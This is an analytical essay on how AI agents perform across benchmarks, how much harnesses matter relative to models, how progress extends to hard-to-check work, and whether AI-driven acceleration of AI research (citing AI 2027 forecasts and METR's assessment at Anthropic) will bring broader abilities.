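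For current models, the data company Snorkel AI publishes a collection of leaderboards that includes Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*. Surge AI has built a test of tax work, Surge AI's *DAYJOB*, in which an attempt must earn at least 95% of the marks to pass. These were the leaders in late November 2026:

| Work | Benchmark | Highest scores (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Command-line engineering | Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Claude Opus 5.5 64.8, Claude Sonnet 5.5 61.8, GPT-6 Astra 58.2 |
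| Senior-level software engineering | Senior SWE-bench | Claude Opus 5.5 39.3, GPT-6 Astra 36.8, Claude Fable 5.1 34.7 |
| Professional work in 55 fields | Agents' Last Exam v1.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon 45.9, Kimi 3.1 Pro 43.4, Claude Opus 5.5 43.4 |
| Legal work | SnorkelLegal | Gemini 4 Argon 46.0, Grok 4.6 40.7, Muse Wonder 38.3 |
| Insurance underwriting | SnorkelUnderwrite 2.0 | Grok 4.7 30.5, GLM 5.3 30.4, Nemotron 3 Ultra 30.0 |
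| Tax | DAYJOB: Tax | Claude Sonnet 5.5 10.8, Claude Fable 5.1 9.6, Claude Opus 5.5 9.2 |

The best coding models are usually good at other work too, but they don't always lead. Opus 5.5 came first on both software tests and close to first on Agents' Last Exam, where the top four models were only four tasks apart out of 122. GPT-6 Astra was fourth, with 42.6%. Claude models also led on tax, where Astra scored 4.8%, but law and underwriting had different leaders. In January, *APEX-Agents* (2026) had already found Gemini 3 Flash ahead of GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on tasks from banking, consulting and law, with a top score of 24%.

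Snorkel AI shows only the top three models for most of these tests and may not have run every model on each, so a model's absence doesn't prove it did badly. Both companies also sell training data, so they have an interest in tests that today's models fail. With those reservations, the pattern fits both the correlations and the smaller differences between companies that Epoch AI found in benchmark scores.

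A high coding score is much weaker evidence that an agent can do a particular job. In June 2026, Codex with GPT-5.5 scored 82% on Terminal-Bench but below 50% on the easiest tier of Agents' Last Exam and under 10% on the hardest. Agents have improved quickly since then. On version 1.1 of the exam, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 30.3% of tasks and the later GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%, both in Codex. But a program can grade the results of all these tasks, so they leave out much of what professionals do.

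### Specialised agents against coding agents

A company that wants an agent for a particular job can use a coding agent or build a harness for that job. Kapoor and colleagues compared specialised harnesses with a simple general one of their own, and the specialised ones usually did better. They did so in 9 of 12 comparisons on CORE-Bench Hard, which asks an agent to reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data, and in 11 of 12 on a small set of software repairs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) cites leaderboard results in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 68% of the software problems in a specialised harness and 34% in the general one.

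Then Claude Code, which nobody had designed for reproducing papers, beat the specialised harness at its own task. In December 2025, *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* reported the following scores, which the Princeton team had validated:

| Model | Specialised harness (%) | Claude Code (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
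| Claude Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

After the team corrected some grading errors, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code reached 95%, and the team declared the benchmark solved. They weren't sure why the harness made such a difference. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work with Claude Code, or the detailed instructions in the specialised harness, which helped weaker models, may have hindered stronger ones.

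Two other comparisons also favor coding agents, though neither is entirely fair. Claude Code solved 32 of 57 scientific-imaging tasks in *Imaging-101* (2026), against 17 for the best model in a team of agents with separate roles. But Claude Code was free to install any software, and the others weren't. On MBABench 2.0, which asks for financial models in spreadsheets, Snorkel AI lists GPT-6 Astra at 15.8% in Codex and 7.9% in ChatGPT, or about 16 and 8 of the 101 tasks.

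Reproducing papers and processing scientific images mostly involve running code, so they suit a coding agent. The spreadsheet tasks are closer to ordinary office work, and the result on them suggests that a harness made for programmers can beat a chat product from the same company, even if both usually fail.

### How much the harness contributes

If a good harness is what makes coding agents useful elsewhere, then companies can spread that benefit by copying software. If the model matters more, the question goes back to how companies train it. The CORE-Bench scores for Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5 show how to separate the two:

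- The average of the four scores is 53.25.
- Opus 4.5 averages 60 across the two harnesses and Opus 4.1 averages 46.5, so the better model adds 6.75 to the overall average.
- Claude Code also averages 60 across the two models, so it adds 6.75 as well.
- If these effects simply added up, Opus 4.5 in Claude Code would score 66.75. It actually scored 78.

The extra 11.25 points come from the pairing of model and harness, which statisticians call an interaction. When each effect is squared and summed over the four scores, the model accounts for 21% of the total variation, the harness for 21% and the interaction for 58%. Each pairing ran only once, so some of that 58% is probably due to chance.

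In *MedicalHarness*, Wang, Zhao and Ding (2026) did the same calculation with much more data. They ran five open models in five harnesses, three times each, on 107 medical tasks such as calculating risk scores, searching patient histories and dealing with insurance denials on websites. On average, the model accounted for 58% of the variation, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12% and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

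On medical administration tasks, Claude Code and Codex had the best average ranks of the five harnesses, ahead of three that weren't made specifically for programming. This is encouraging for the coding-agent design, since the work is very different from programming. But the best harness beat the runner-up by more than chance would explain in only 2 of 20 combinations of model and task type. Both times, it was Claude Code with GPT-OSS-120B.

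On the calculations and the patient histories, the harnesses differed mostly in how often the agent gave an answer. When every harness produced an answer, their scores were usually within 6 points. With one model, ZeroClaw hit its one-hour limit in 50 of 96 attempts at the calculations. Failing to finish can therefore lower a harness's score a lot, but a working harness doesn't seem to add much medical competence.

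Liu and Han (2026), in *What Does a Harness Buy?*, repeated runs of the same model in the same harness to see how much scores change when nothing else does, a control that most earlier comparisons lacked. On the hardest software tasks, switching between Claude Code, OpenCode and a minimal harness changed the outcome of 13% of tasks, the same share as repeating the run in one harness. They also tested one model, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, on office-like work. On 400 spreadsheet tasks, all six runs scored between 87.0% and 88.8%. On 150 data-analysis tasks, scores ranged from 71.3% to 76.0%, but two runs in the same harness could differ by 4 points.

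The minimal harness gave the model only a command line, while the other two had long instructions and many specialised tools. Most of this engineering made little difference to the scores, but for one model the most expensive harness cost three to four times as much as the cheapest.

Other researchers have reported much bigger effects, but some of those results come from tiny samples. In *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026), changing the harness moved GPT-4o's score on customer-service tasks by 0.267, or 4 tasks out of 15, and noise alone could account for 2 of those. Others come from faulty connections between a harness and the test. Liu and Han cite a harness that scored 19.1% with a minimal adapter to the benchmark and 73.4% with a complete one.

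Harnesses may also matter less as models improve. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) collected software-repair scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet that ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. For Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range was 73.2% to 77.6%. The CORE-Bench results are a reason not to rely on this trend, because Opus 4.5 was the strongest model there and gained the most from Claude Code. Still, most of the evidence suggests that once a company has a harness that finishes its jobs and suits its model, it will need a better model to improve its contract reviewer.

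## How far progress reaches into work that is hard to check

If a company's contract reviewer can't improve without a better model, it matters which abilities the next model will improve. The verifiable-first view predicts that ability will grow fastest where a program can easily check the answer, and lag where it can't. The other two views also allow for a lag, but they predict that much of it will disappear without anyone building new graders.

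The prediction is awkward to test because people use "hard to check" for three different difficulties:

- Some tasks are hard to score. Experts disagree about whether a philosophical argument is any good, and there is no answer key.
- Some take place in messy surroundings, where information is missing, other people react and mistakes are hard to undo.
- Some rely on perception or physical action, such as reading a blurred photograph or driving a car.

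A task can have any one of these difficulties without the others:

| Task | Easy to score? | Messy surroundings? | Needs perception or action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proving a theorem in Lean | Yes | No | No |
| Judging a philosophical argument | No | No | No |
| Counting the mugs in a photograph | Yes | No | Yes |
| Running a café at a profit | Yes, but slowly | Yes | Yes |

Contract review can involve three difficulties, and only the first is really about checking. The recommendation is hard to score, only the finance director knows why the company keeps a certain tool, and some of the contracts may be bad scans.

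### METR's November results

The best recent evidence on growth comes from METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which reports that time horizons on METR's largely software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. The longest horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. That rise over 20 months is a doubling every 4.2 months, close to METR's figure even though the tasks have changed. The models also usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested on coding and optimisation.

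This is much faster than the long-run trend. In January, METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 196 days for 2019 to 2025.

The growth rate is more reliable than the horizons themselves. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, the blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reworked METR's analysis to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But if METR's human times were all off by as much as one professional typically differs from another, the horizons would change by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a 27-hour horizon could be anywhere from 12 to 62 hours. METR may also have used stronger professionals on the harder tasks, which could bias the doubling time too, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this.

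METR also tested models on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, describes two of them. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

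Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks. The two findings are compatible. Suppose METR's staff rated each design out of ten and called anything above seven useful. If the average rose from two to five, the designs would be much better, but none might be useful yet. A further improvement of the same size might make many of them useful at once. Managers care about how many designs are useful, but that count is a poor early sign of progress.

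Researchers can measure work that has no answer key by collecting experts' judgements and checking how closely a model's judgements match them. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, describes one such test, LMCA, which the nonprofit Redwood Research built from more than a thousand arguments in decision theory, philosophy and AI safety. Extrapolating the trend since 2023, Todd expects models to match the experts in the first half of 2028. However, because the test measures agreement with experts, a model with better judgement than theirs would lose marks where it disagreed with them.

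So models are weaker at judgement than at coding, as the verifiable-first view predicts. It is much harder to tell whether their judgement is also improving more slowly, because progress in judgement is measured in points of agreement with philosophers and progress in coding in doublings of a software time horizon, and there is no known way to convert one into the other.

### How far behind other fields are

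In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR tried to use time horizon as a common unit for comparing fields. Its original tasks covered software and research, so it calculated horizons from tests in other fields. METR summarises the result as similar exponential trends at different levels. In preliminary figures, models had roughly similar horizons on software, contest mathematics, science questions, understanding video and driving, but their horizon for operating a computer through its screen was about 100 times shorter.

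Those figures describe models from mid-2025, so all the levels are now out of date, but the pattern is still informative. As Patel points out, operating a computer is easy to check, so the largest gap in METR's comparison was in checkable work. The comparison provides little information about uncheckable work, because measuring a time horizon requires tasks that an agent either completes or doesn't.

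A gap of 100 times sounds permanent, but it may not be. If two fields double at the same pace, the one that is behind trails by

delay = doubling time × log₂(ratio of the horizons)

A ratio of 100 is about 6.64 doublings, so with a doubling time of 3.6 months, the delay is about 24 months. In two years, agents would handle on-screen tasks as well as they handle software tasks today.

If the horizon in the weaker field doubles only every 7.2 months, it would grow about 10-fold over the next two years while the software horizon grows about 100-fold, so the ratio between them would widen from 100 to 1,000. The same gap today can therefore mean a short lag or one that keeps growing, depending on the weaker field's growth rate. People who argue about whether AI is "bad at" some kind of work often focus on the current gap, which matters less than the growth rate.

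Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three measures, which were concentrated in programming and mathematics, and it warns that progress on work that is harder to verify may not have sped up as much. It didn't find the same acceleration on WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning programs without external tools, even though a program can score that work too. Epoch AI suggests that developers haven't focused their reinforcement learning on this setup, but it also had only about a year of earlier data to compare with. If the suggestion is right, easy checking makes fast progress possible, but developers still have to target the task in training.

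### Easy questions with easy answers

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google, 2026) is a sharper test of whether checkability explains what models are bad at, because its questions are easy to answer and to mark. One asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. Another asks for the colour of the third letter of each word in a neon sign. The exam has 136 questions like these and three close variants of each, for 544 in all. A variant might rename the people or rearrange the picture, but it needs the same skill.

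Each model attempted every question six times. The researchers then worked out how often a model would get all four of four attempts right. If it was right c times out of six, that probability is

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4)

where C(c, 4) is the number of ways to choose four attempts from c. For a whole family of four questions, they multiply the four probabilities together.

This standard is severe. Suppose a model answers each of the four questions in a family six times, getting three of them right every time and the fourth right five times. It has answered 23 of 24 correctly, or 96%, but its consistency score for the family is only C(5, 4)/C(6, 4) = 5/15, or 33%.

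The five best of the 18 models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average consistency score was 85.8%. Across all 18 models, the gap between solving a family at least once and solving it every time ranged from 7.6 to 80.1 percentage points.

The best models are close to perfect on most of these questions and unreliable on a few. If a model were right 97% of the time and its errors fell at random, it would get 16 answers in a row right only 61% of the time (0.97¹⁶). The real figure is much higher, so the errors must be concentrated in certain families of questions.

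Four people answered each of the 136 original questions, usually in about a minute, and 90.8% of their answers were correct. The best models were somewhat more accurate on a single attempt than an individual person, although the models also answered the variants. Kelly and colleagues didn't measure how consistent people are, so the results can't show that models are less consistent than people.

The choice of questions also makes models look worse than they are at easy tasks in general. Kelly and colleagues kept a question only if at least one of several older models had got it wrong. But 16 of the 18 models they tested came out after they had finished collecting questions, so they didn't choose questions because those 16 got them wrong.

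The most important result for the verifiable-first view is that visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers. Images appeared in 58% of the questions, so if all the visual errors came from those questions, a question with an image was about twice as likely to be answered wrongly as one without. Longer reasoning also helped far less with images than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026), which has 2,876 short questions that people find easy, likewise found consistent weaknesses in models' visual perception.

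The answer to these questions, a number of mugs, is very easy to check. The questions meet nearly all of Wei's conditions for work that AI should learn easily. Yet models do worse on them than on some university mathematics, so ease of checking alone can't explain what models are good at.

One possible reason is that models miss the faint steam. Reinforcement learning can reward a model for using what it sees, but a model that doesn't pick up the steam can't reason its way to the right number. Patel's explanation for slow progress on computer use, that good visual training data is scarce, may apply here too. Developers may also have cared less about this kind of task than about code. A defender of Wei's law can point out that 96% to 98% is nearly solved, and that the law is about what developers can train, not what they have trained so far.

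The weakness may matter less for agents than for models on their own. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools, whereas an agent reading a scanned contract can enlarge the page or write a program to check that the columns in a price table add up. Such a check wouldn't help with a handwritten note in the margin, because there is nothing to check the note against.

### Clean tasks and messy work

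METR acknowledges that its tasks are self-contained and well specified, while most jobs draw on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and familiarity with the project. A two-hour task on METR's scale is therefore one that a new hire could do in two hours, and an employee of five years might do it much faster. METR's original research found that agents did worse on messier tasks. In later work, their performance also dropped substantially when METR judged the whole result instead of relying on automatic scoring.

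The last two findings describe different problems. One is that the scoring is too narrow, as when an agent working in a clean environment adds a feature that passes every test but leaves the code unreadable. The other is that the environment is messy, as when an agent writes excellent code for a customer who has since changed their mind. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* discusses METR's list of 16 "messiness factors", which covers differences of the second kind. METR's tasks mostly don't change while the agent works, and few of them penalize a mistake heavily. In a contract negotiation, a vendor can change its position and take advantage of the agent's mistakes.

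AI companies' internal data gives some idea of the size of the gap. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) examined how well coding agents do in the company's research. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks lasting two to four hours. They completed 79% of the tasks that involved checking on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. The 75% failure rate is evidence against a neat line between coding and other work, because inference software is code, and engineers can measure whether it is correct and fast.

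*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time inside OpenAI and Google with benchmark-based estimates for the same models. Naam's figures imply that this length was about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google. The benchmark-based estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively.

The comparison has weak points. Naam extrapolated those longer horizons, which METR didn't measure, from the Epoch Capabilities Index, and critics have objected that the index may not be suited to this. Some of the jobs employees gave their agents may also have been impossible, which would lower the success rate whatever the model's ability. Even if Naam's ratio is several times too large, the gap would still be big.

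OpenAI's figures also suggest that task length isn't the main problem. Agents complete nearly half of tasks that last two to four hours, but by Naam's figures they complete 80% only when tasks shrink to about 12 minutes. Making a task more than ten times shorter therefore removes only about three fifths of the failures. Whatever causes the rest, such as missing context or an unclear request, must be common in short tasks too.

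Outside the AI companies, researchers have started putting agents in charge of small businesses. Wiblin describes agents that run simulated vending machines, agents in an "AI Village" that organise live events, and AI managers at a real café and a real shop that deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. He calls these odd experiments the best attempts so far to measure the gap between clean and messy work.

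Researchers can restart a vending-machine simulator as often as they like, so they can tell a good manager from a lucky one, and a developer could train an agent on it. But the simulated customers behave only in ways that the programmers thought of. A real café also tests how the manager handles events that nobody programmed, such as an inspector asking for an unexpected form or a barista quitting. However, a trial in one café over one summer might make a profit because of the weather, and nobody can run the same summer again with a human manager for comparison.

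These trials also show why "hard to check" is a misleading name for messy work. A business's bank balance is a clear score, but it arrives late and depends on hundreds of earlier decisions, so it gives little indication of which ones were good. Reinforcement learning already has this problem when one bad tool call ruins an otherwise sensible attempt, and the problem is far worse over a year of running a shop.

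Wiblin regards the gap as unresolved, and he found the evidence of acceleration in early 2026 less decisive than it first looked. Tests of newer models haven't settled the matter. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee.

### A limit or a delay

All this could mean either that models generalise only to a limited extent beyond the work they practise, in which case judgement and messy work will fall further behind coding, or that these abilities are improving as coding did, a few years later.

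Todd thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on tasks that are hard to verify, and that people confuse being worse at something with improving at it slowly. In his view, tasks vary in how easy they are to check, so the usual training methods still work on hard-to-check tasks but take longer. He also thinks skills carry over from tasks that are easier to check. In one of his examples, a set of realistic legal tasks, GPT-5.4 couldn't complete any in March 2026, and by November GPT-6.2 could complete about 16%. He allows that research taste, conceptual reasoning and creative writing may be improving more slowly than average, though probably still fast.

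The range of examples is impressive, but some are better evidence than others. Todd reports that about 20% of books are now more than a quarter AI-generated and that such books bring in about 10% of revenue. This shows that people buy them, not that they are good. Like Wei's benchmarks, Todd's charts also leave out work that no one has found a way to measure, so they don't show how fast that work is improving, if at all.

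The argument for a limit has the opposite weakness, because its supporters can always point to work that models currently do badly, then to something else once models improve. To make a useful claim, they have to name a kind of work in advance and predict that models will still be bad at it in, say, 2029.

Even if Todd is right about the delay, its cause matters. Legal scores might have risen because skills carried over from mathematics and code, which would support the general-capability view, or because developers wrote rubrics for legal work and trained models on them, as the verifiable-first view expects. A law firm needn't care which explanation is right, but a company that wants an agent for a small, unusual trade should care a lot. If progress depends on rubrics, the company will have to wait for someone to build a grader that few other customers want.

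To tell these explanations apart, researchers need a task that is hard to score and that developers have little reason to train on. METR's task of designing evaluations comes fairly close. METR's own researchers have to judge each design, so a developer can't easily train a model on a million attempts, and hardly anyone buys an AI model to design evaluations. If models start producing useful designs over the next year or two, it will be hard to attribute that to training on the task. If they still produce none while the software tasks they can complete grow from days to months in length, the case for a limit on progress in hard-to-check work will be much stronger than it is now.

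## Whether automating AI research would bring the other abilities

People who debate whether progress in hard-to-check work will be limited or delayed usually assume that humans will keep doing AI research. If AI takes over much of that research, abilities that agents lack today, such as good judgement about contracts, could arrive much sooner than past trends suggest. This version of the coding-first view only requires coding agents to speed up research, not coding skill to carry over to office work.

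### From automated coder to automated researcher

The best-known account of the steps is *AI 2027*, a scenario that the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in April 2025. It begins with a "superhuman coder", which AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* defines as an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company does, but much faster and more cheaply. The company that builds it runs many copies, which speeds up its research. The next milestone is a superhuman AI researcher, which can do the whole job of the best human AI researcher. Automated researchers then improve AI until it is much better than the best people at virtually all cognitive work. In this scenario, AI gets better at contract review during this process because training methods improve, not because it practices coding.

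AI 2027's *Takeoff Forecast* dates these steps by estimating how long each would take human researchers without AI help or extra training compute, then adjusting for AI's contribution. It gives a 15% chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman researcher. Otherwise, its median estimate of the gap is four years of human research, with an 80% interval of 1.5 to 10 years. It assumes that superhuman coders would make algorithms improve five times as fast, which would shorten the median to less than ten months and the interval to between four months and two years. The gap would be shorter still if the speed-up grew during that time.

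The authors have revised their forecasts several times. In the scenario, the superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. *AI Futures Model* (AI Futures Project, 2025), published in December 2025, put the full automation of coding three to five years later than the earlier model had, largely because the authors now expected less help from AI before then. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) then moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028, because agents had improved faster than expected. Kokotajlo had also been impressed by Claude Opus 4.6, which led him to cut the task length he thought an Automated Coder would have to handle from three years to one.

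By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had a method they preferred to extrapolating task lengths. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, they estimate the multiple by which AI speeds up engineers at AI companies, subtract one, and assume that the remainder keeps doubling. A speed-up of 1.5 would become 2, then 3, then 5. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, gave only a 50% chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

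In November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues changed their minds again because of new evidence from Anthropic. They all now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown (*Q3.5 Timelines Update*, 2026).

Under the newer definitions, an AI company has an Automated Coder when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. It has a superhuman AI researcher when it would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Both definitions compare AI without people to people without AI. A company could meet either definition while a team of people and AI still did much better than AI alone, so people could remain a bottleneck after both milestones.

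### How far faster coding speeds up research

Suppose a research project takes 100 hours, half spent coding and half on other work, such as deciding what to try and interpreting results. If AI makes coding ten times faster, the coding takes 5 hours and the other work still takes 50. The project then takes 55 hours, so research is about 1.8 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, research would only double in speed.

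This calculation assumes that every project needs the same mix of work. In practice, a researcher who can get code written cheaply might test five ideas instead of spending a week working out which is best. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, models this with a standard formula from economics:

speed-up = [b × g^(s − 1) + (1 − b)]^(1 ÷ (s − 1))

Here b is the share of time that went on coding before AI, g is how much faster coding has become, and s measures how easily extra code can replace other work. When s is 0, it can't replace any, and the formula gives the simple calculation above. When s is exactly 1, the formula becomes g^b. With coding at half of research time, the speed-ups are:

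| Can extra code replace other work? | Coding 2× faster | Coding 10× faster | Coding 100× faster | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No (s = 0) | 1.3 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2 |
| A little (s = 0.5) | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 4 |
| Fairly well (s = 1) | 1.4 | 3.2 | 10 | None |

The assumption about replacement matters little while the speed-up in coding is small, but a great deal once coding is very fast. People who disagree about s can therefore agree about today's coding tools but make very different forecasts.

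Anthropic reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa argues that other work can't be a strict bottleneck, since even instant coding would then only double the amount of code. In his model, eight times as much code implies that researchers get about 2.8 times as much done. He lowers this estimate to about 2.5 because AI helps more with unimportant code than with important code.

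Lines of code are a poor measure of research, though. Anthropic says its figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In an earlier METR experiment, developers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI, and correcting for that lowers Kwa's estimate to around 2. Researchers may also write programs they barely need because writing them has become easy. Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion.

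Research also needs computers to run experiments on. Kwa cites a rough formula from the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

research speed-up = (labour speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45

If researchers work 1.8 times as fast but have no extra compute, research goes only about 1.4 times as fast (1.8^0.55). To double the pace of research, AI would have to make researchers about 3.5 times as fast. Better coding alone couldn't do that in the simplest model, where coding takes half of research time, because even instant coding would only make researchers twice as fast.

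### What changes if AI also chooses the experiments

An AI that chooses experiments well saves researchers' time and gets more out of each hour of computing. Jaffe and Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, measured the second effect. They gave AI models and people eight open-ended research problems, such as selecting training data and modelling human preferences. The model or person only designed the experiments and interpreted the results. One coding agent, running on Claude Opus 4.8, wrote and ran the programs for every participant, so differences in coding skill couldn't affect the comparison. Each attempt could use one high-end Nvidia chip for up to 40 hours.

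The researchers recruited 24 experts, had at least two try each problem, and compared the models with the best human attempt. A model that reached the expert's final result in 20 hours instead of 40 would have a compute multiplier of 2. Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost $282 on average, while the experts' attempts cost $9,123, including their pay.

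The same formula gives a rough idea of how much this could matter. Suppose that AI makes coding ten times faster, then also makes half of the other work ten times faster, and finally makes experiments 2.3 times as efficient:

| What AI improves | Labour speed-up | Gain in experimental efficiency | Research speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding only | 1.8 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| Coding and half of the other work | 3.1 | 1.0 | 1.9 |
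| The same, plus the choice of experiments | 3.1 | 2.3 | 2.7 |

These numbers are only illustrative. The last row is based on small experiments run one at a time on a single chip, and the result may not hold for a company that runs many large ones at once. But the table shows why forecasters care about experiments, since going from 1.4 to 2.7 takes abilities that a pure coding agent doesn't need.

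Those abilities seem to be improving fast. According to Jaffe and Sherburn, the best models' compute multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Models are therefore catching up with experts' results much sooner in each attempt. But the quality of their final results has doubled every 14.6 months throughout. A company that wants new discoveries should probably care more about the final results.

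The models also had some weaknesses as researchers. The strongest human experts first measured how much results varied by chance, then ignored any improvement smaller than that. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether an improvement was due to chance. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model label 540 of the AI-designed submissions by originality, and none contained a component that was new to the literature. None of the experts' submissions did either, so the problems may not have required invention.

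The most relevant limit is that every problem came with a quick, reliable score. On four of the problems, the researchers removed the score and told the models only roughly what a good result was. Opus 5.0's multiplier fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and the older Opus 4.5's fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With so few problems, chance could explain both drops, and the human experts never attempted the problems without scores. Still, researchers often work without a good score, and nobody has one for contract recommendations. TasteVal also gave the models their problems, so it doesn't test whether they can recognise which problems are worth solving.

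### What METR found at Anthropic

The most direct evidence comes from METR staff who spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026, looking at internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is quite uncertain about this and wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

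Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports METR's estimate that scores on Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. METR suggests this drop may have occurred because the index understated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

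METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, though other causes probably mattered more in late 2025. It is confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. But Epoch AI had found an earlier acceleration that seemed to coincide with the first reasoning models in 2024, when AI could do little research. A new training method can evidently speed up progress without AI doing the research, which makes it hard to tell what caused any acceleration.

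Outsiders can't check METR's reasoning on this point, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The company said it wanted to keep back information that could speed up its competitors. Publicly released models make a weaker case for the acceleration. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, says that someone looking only at those could see one jump, at the release of Claude Mythos, and otherwise a steady pace. He thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule that reading out. ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement, in which AI improves AI.)

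If AI accounts for 80% of the extra pace, the 1.9 becomes 1 + 0.8 × 0.9, or about 1.7. Lifland and colleagues use the same figure and say it puts the real world five months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario, which is the main reason for their new forecast.

The figure sounds modest, but Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that researchers must be working much more than twice as fast. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the redacted evidence. Her reasoning has three steps:

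1. A model's capability depends on both its algorithms and its training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving perhaps two to three times as fast to double overall progress.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If these matter equally and the compute for experiments hasn't grown any faster, the labour speed-up must be the square of that, or roughly four to nine times.
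3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. To keep up the new pace, the labour speed-up may now have to be about ten times.

Anthropic's staff have informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits. But each step in Cotra's calculation adds uncertainty, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. If the true acceleration is 1.4 times, squaring it gives only about 2, although the other two steps would raise that somewhat.

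If coding was half of research time and other work is a strict bottleneck, AI can't produce the fourfold labour speed-up Cotra estimates unless it also makes the other work at least twice as fast. For the coding-first view, this means that if she is right, either code that is quick to produce replaces a lot of other work, or AI already helps with much more than code. In the second case, some of the speed-up comes from AI's broader abilities rather than from coding.

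People still direct that research. METR found that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training entirely on its own, although researchers described "signs of life". According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration within the next year. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that Anthropic's models may have crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research by mid-July.

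None of this shows that the missing abilities are developing faster. The index mostly covers well-specified tasks, and METR says its link to broader real-world ability is uncertain. If Anthropic's researchers are twice as productive but use the gain for work that a program can grade, contract review may improve no faster than before.

### The case for broad automation first

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, then both at Epoch AI, argued against the whole sequence in March 2025. They made two claims that people often conflate. The first is that most of AI's economic value will come from doing ordinary work throughout the economy, not from automating research. The second is that research itself needs broad abilities. A researcher has to stay organised over months, work with other people, and cope with unfamiliar tools and unexpected problems. An AI that could do all this could already do many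 other jobs.

If the second claim is right, automating AI research can't bring the other abilities, because an AI would need most of them before it could automate the research. For example, an AI that could fully replace a researcher at Anthropic could probably also find out why a finance director keeps a rarely used tool.

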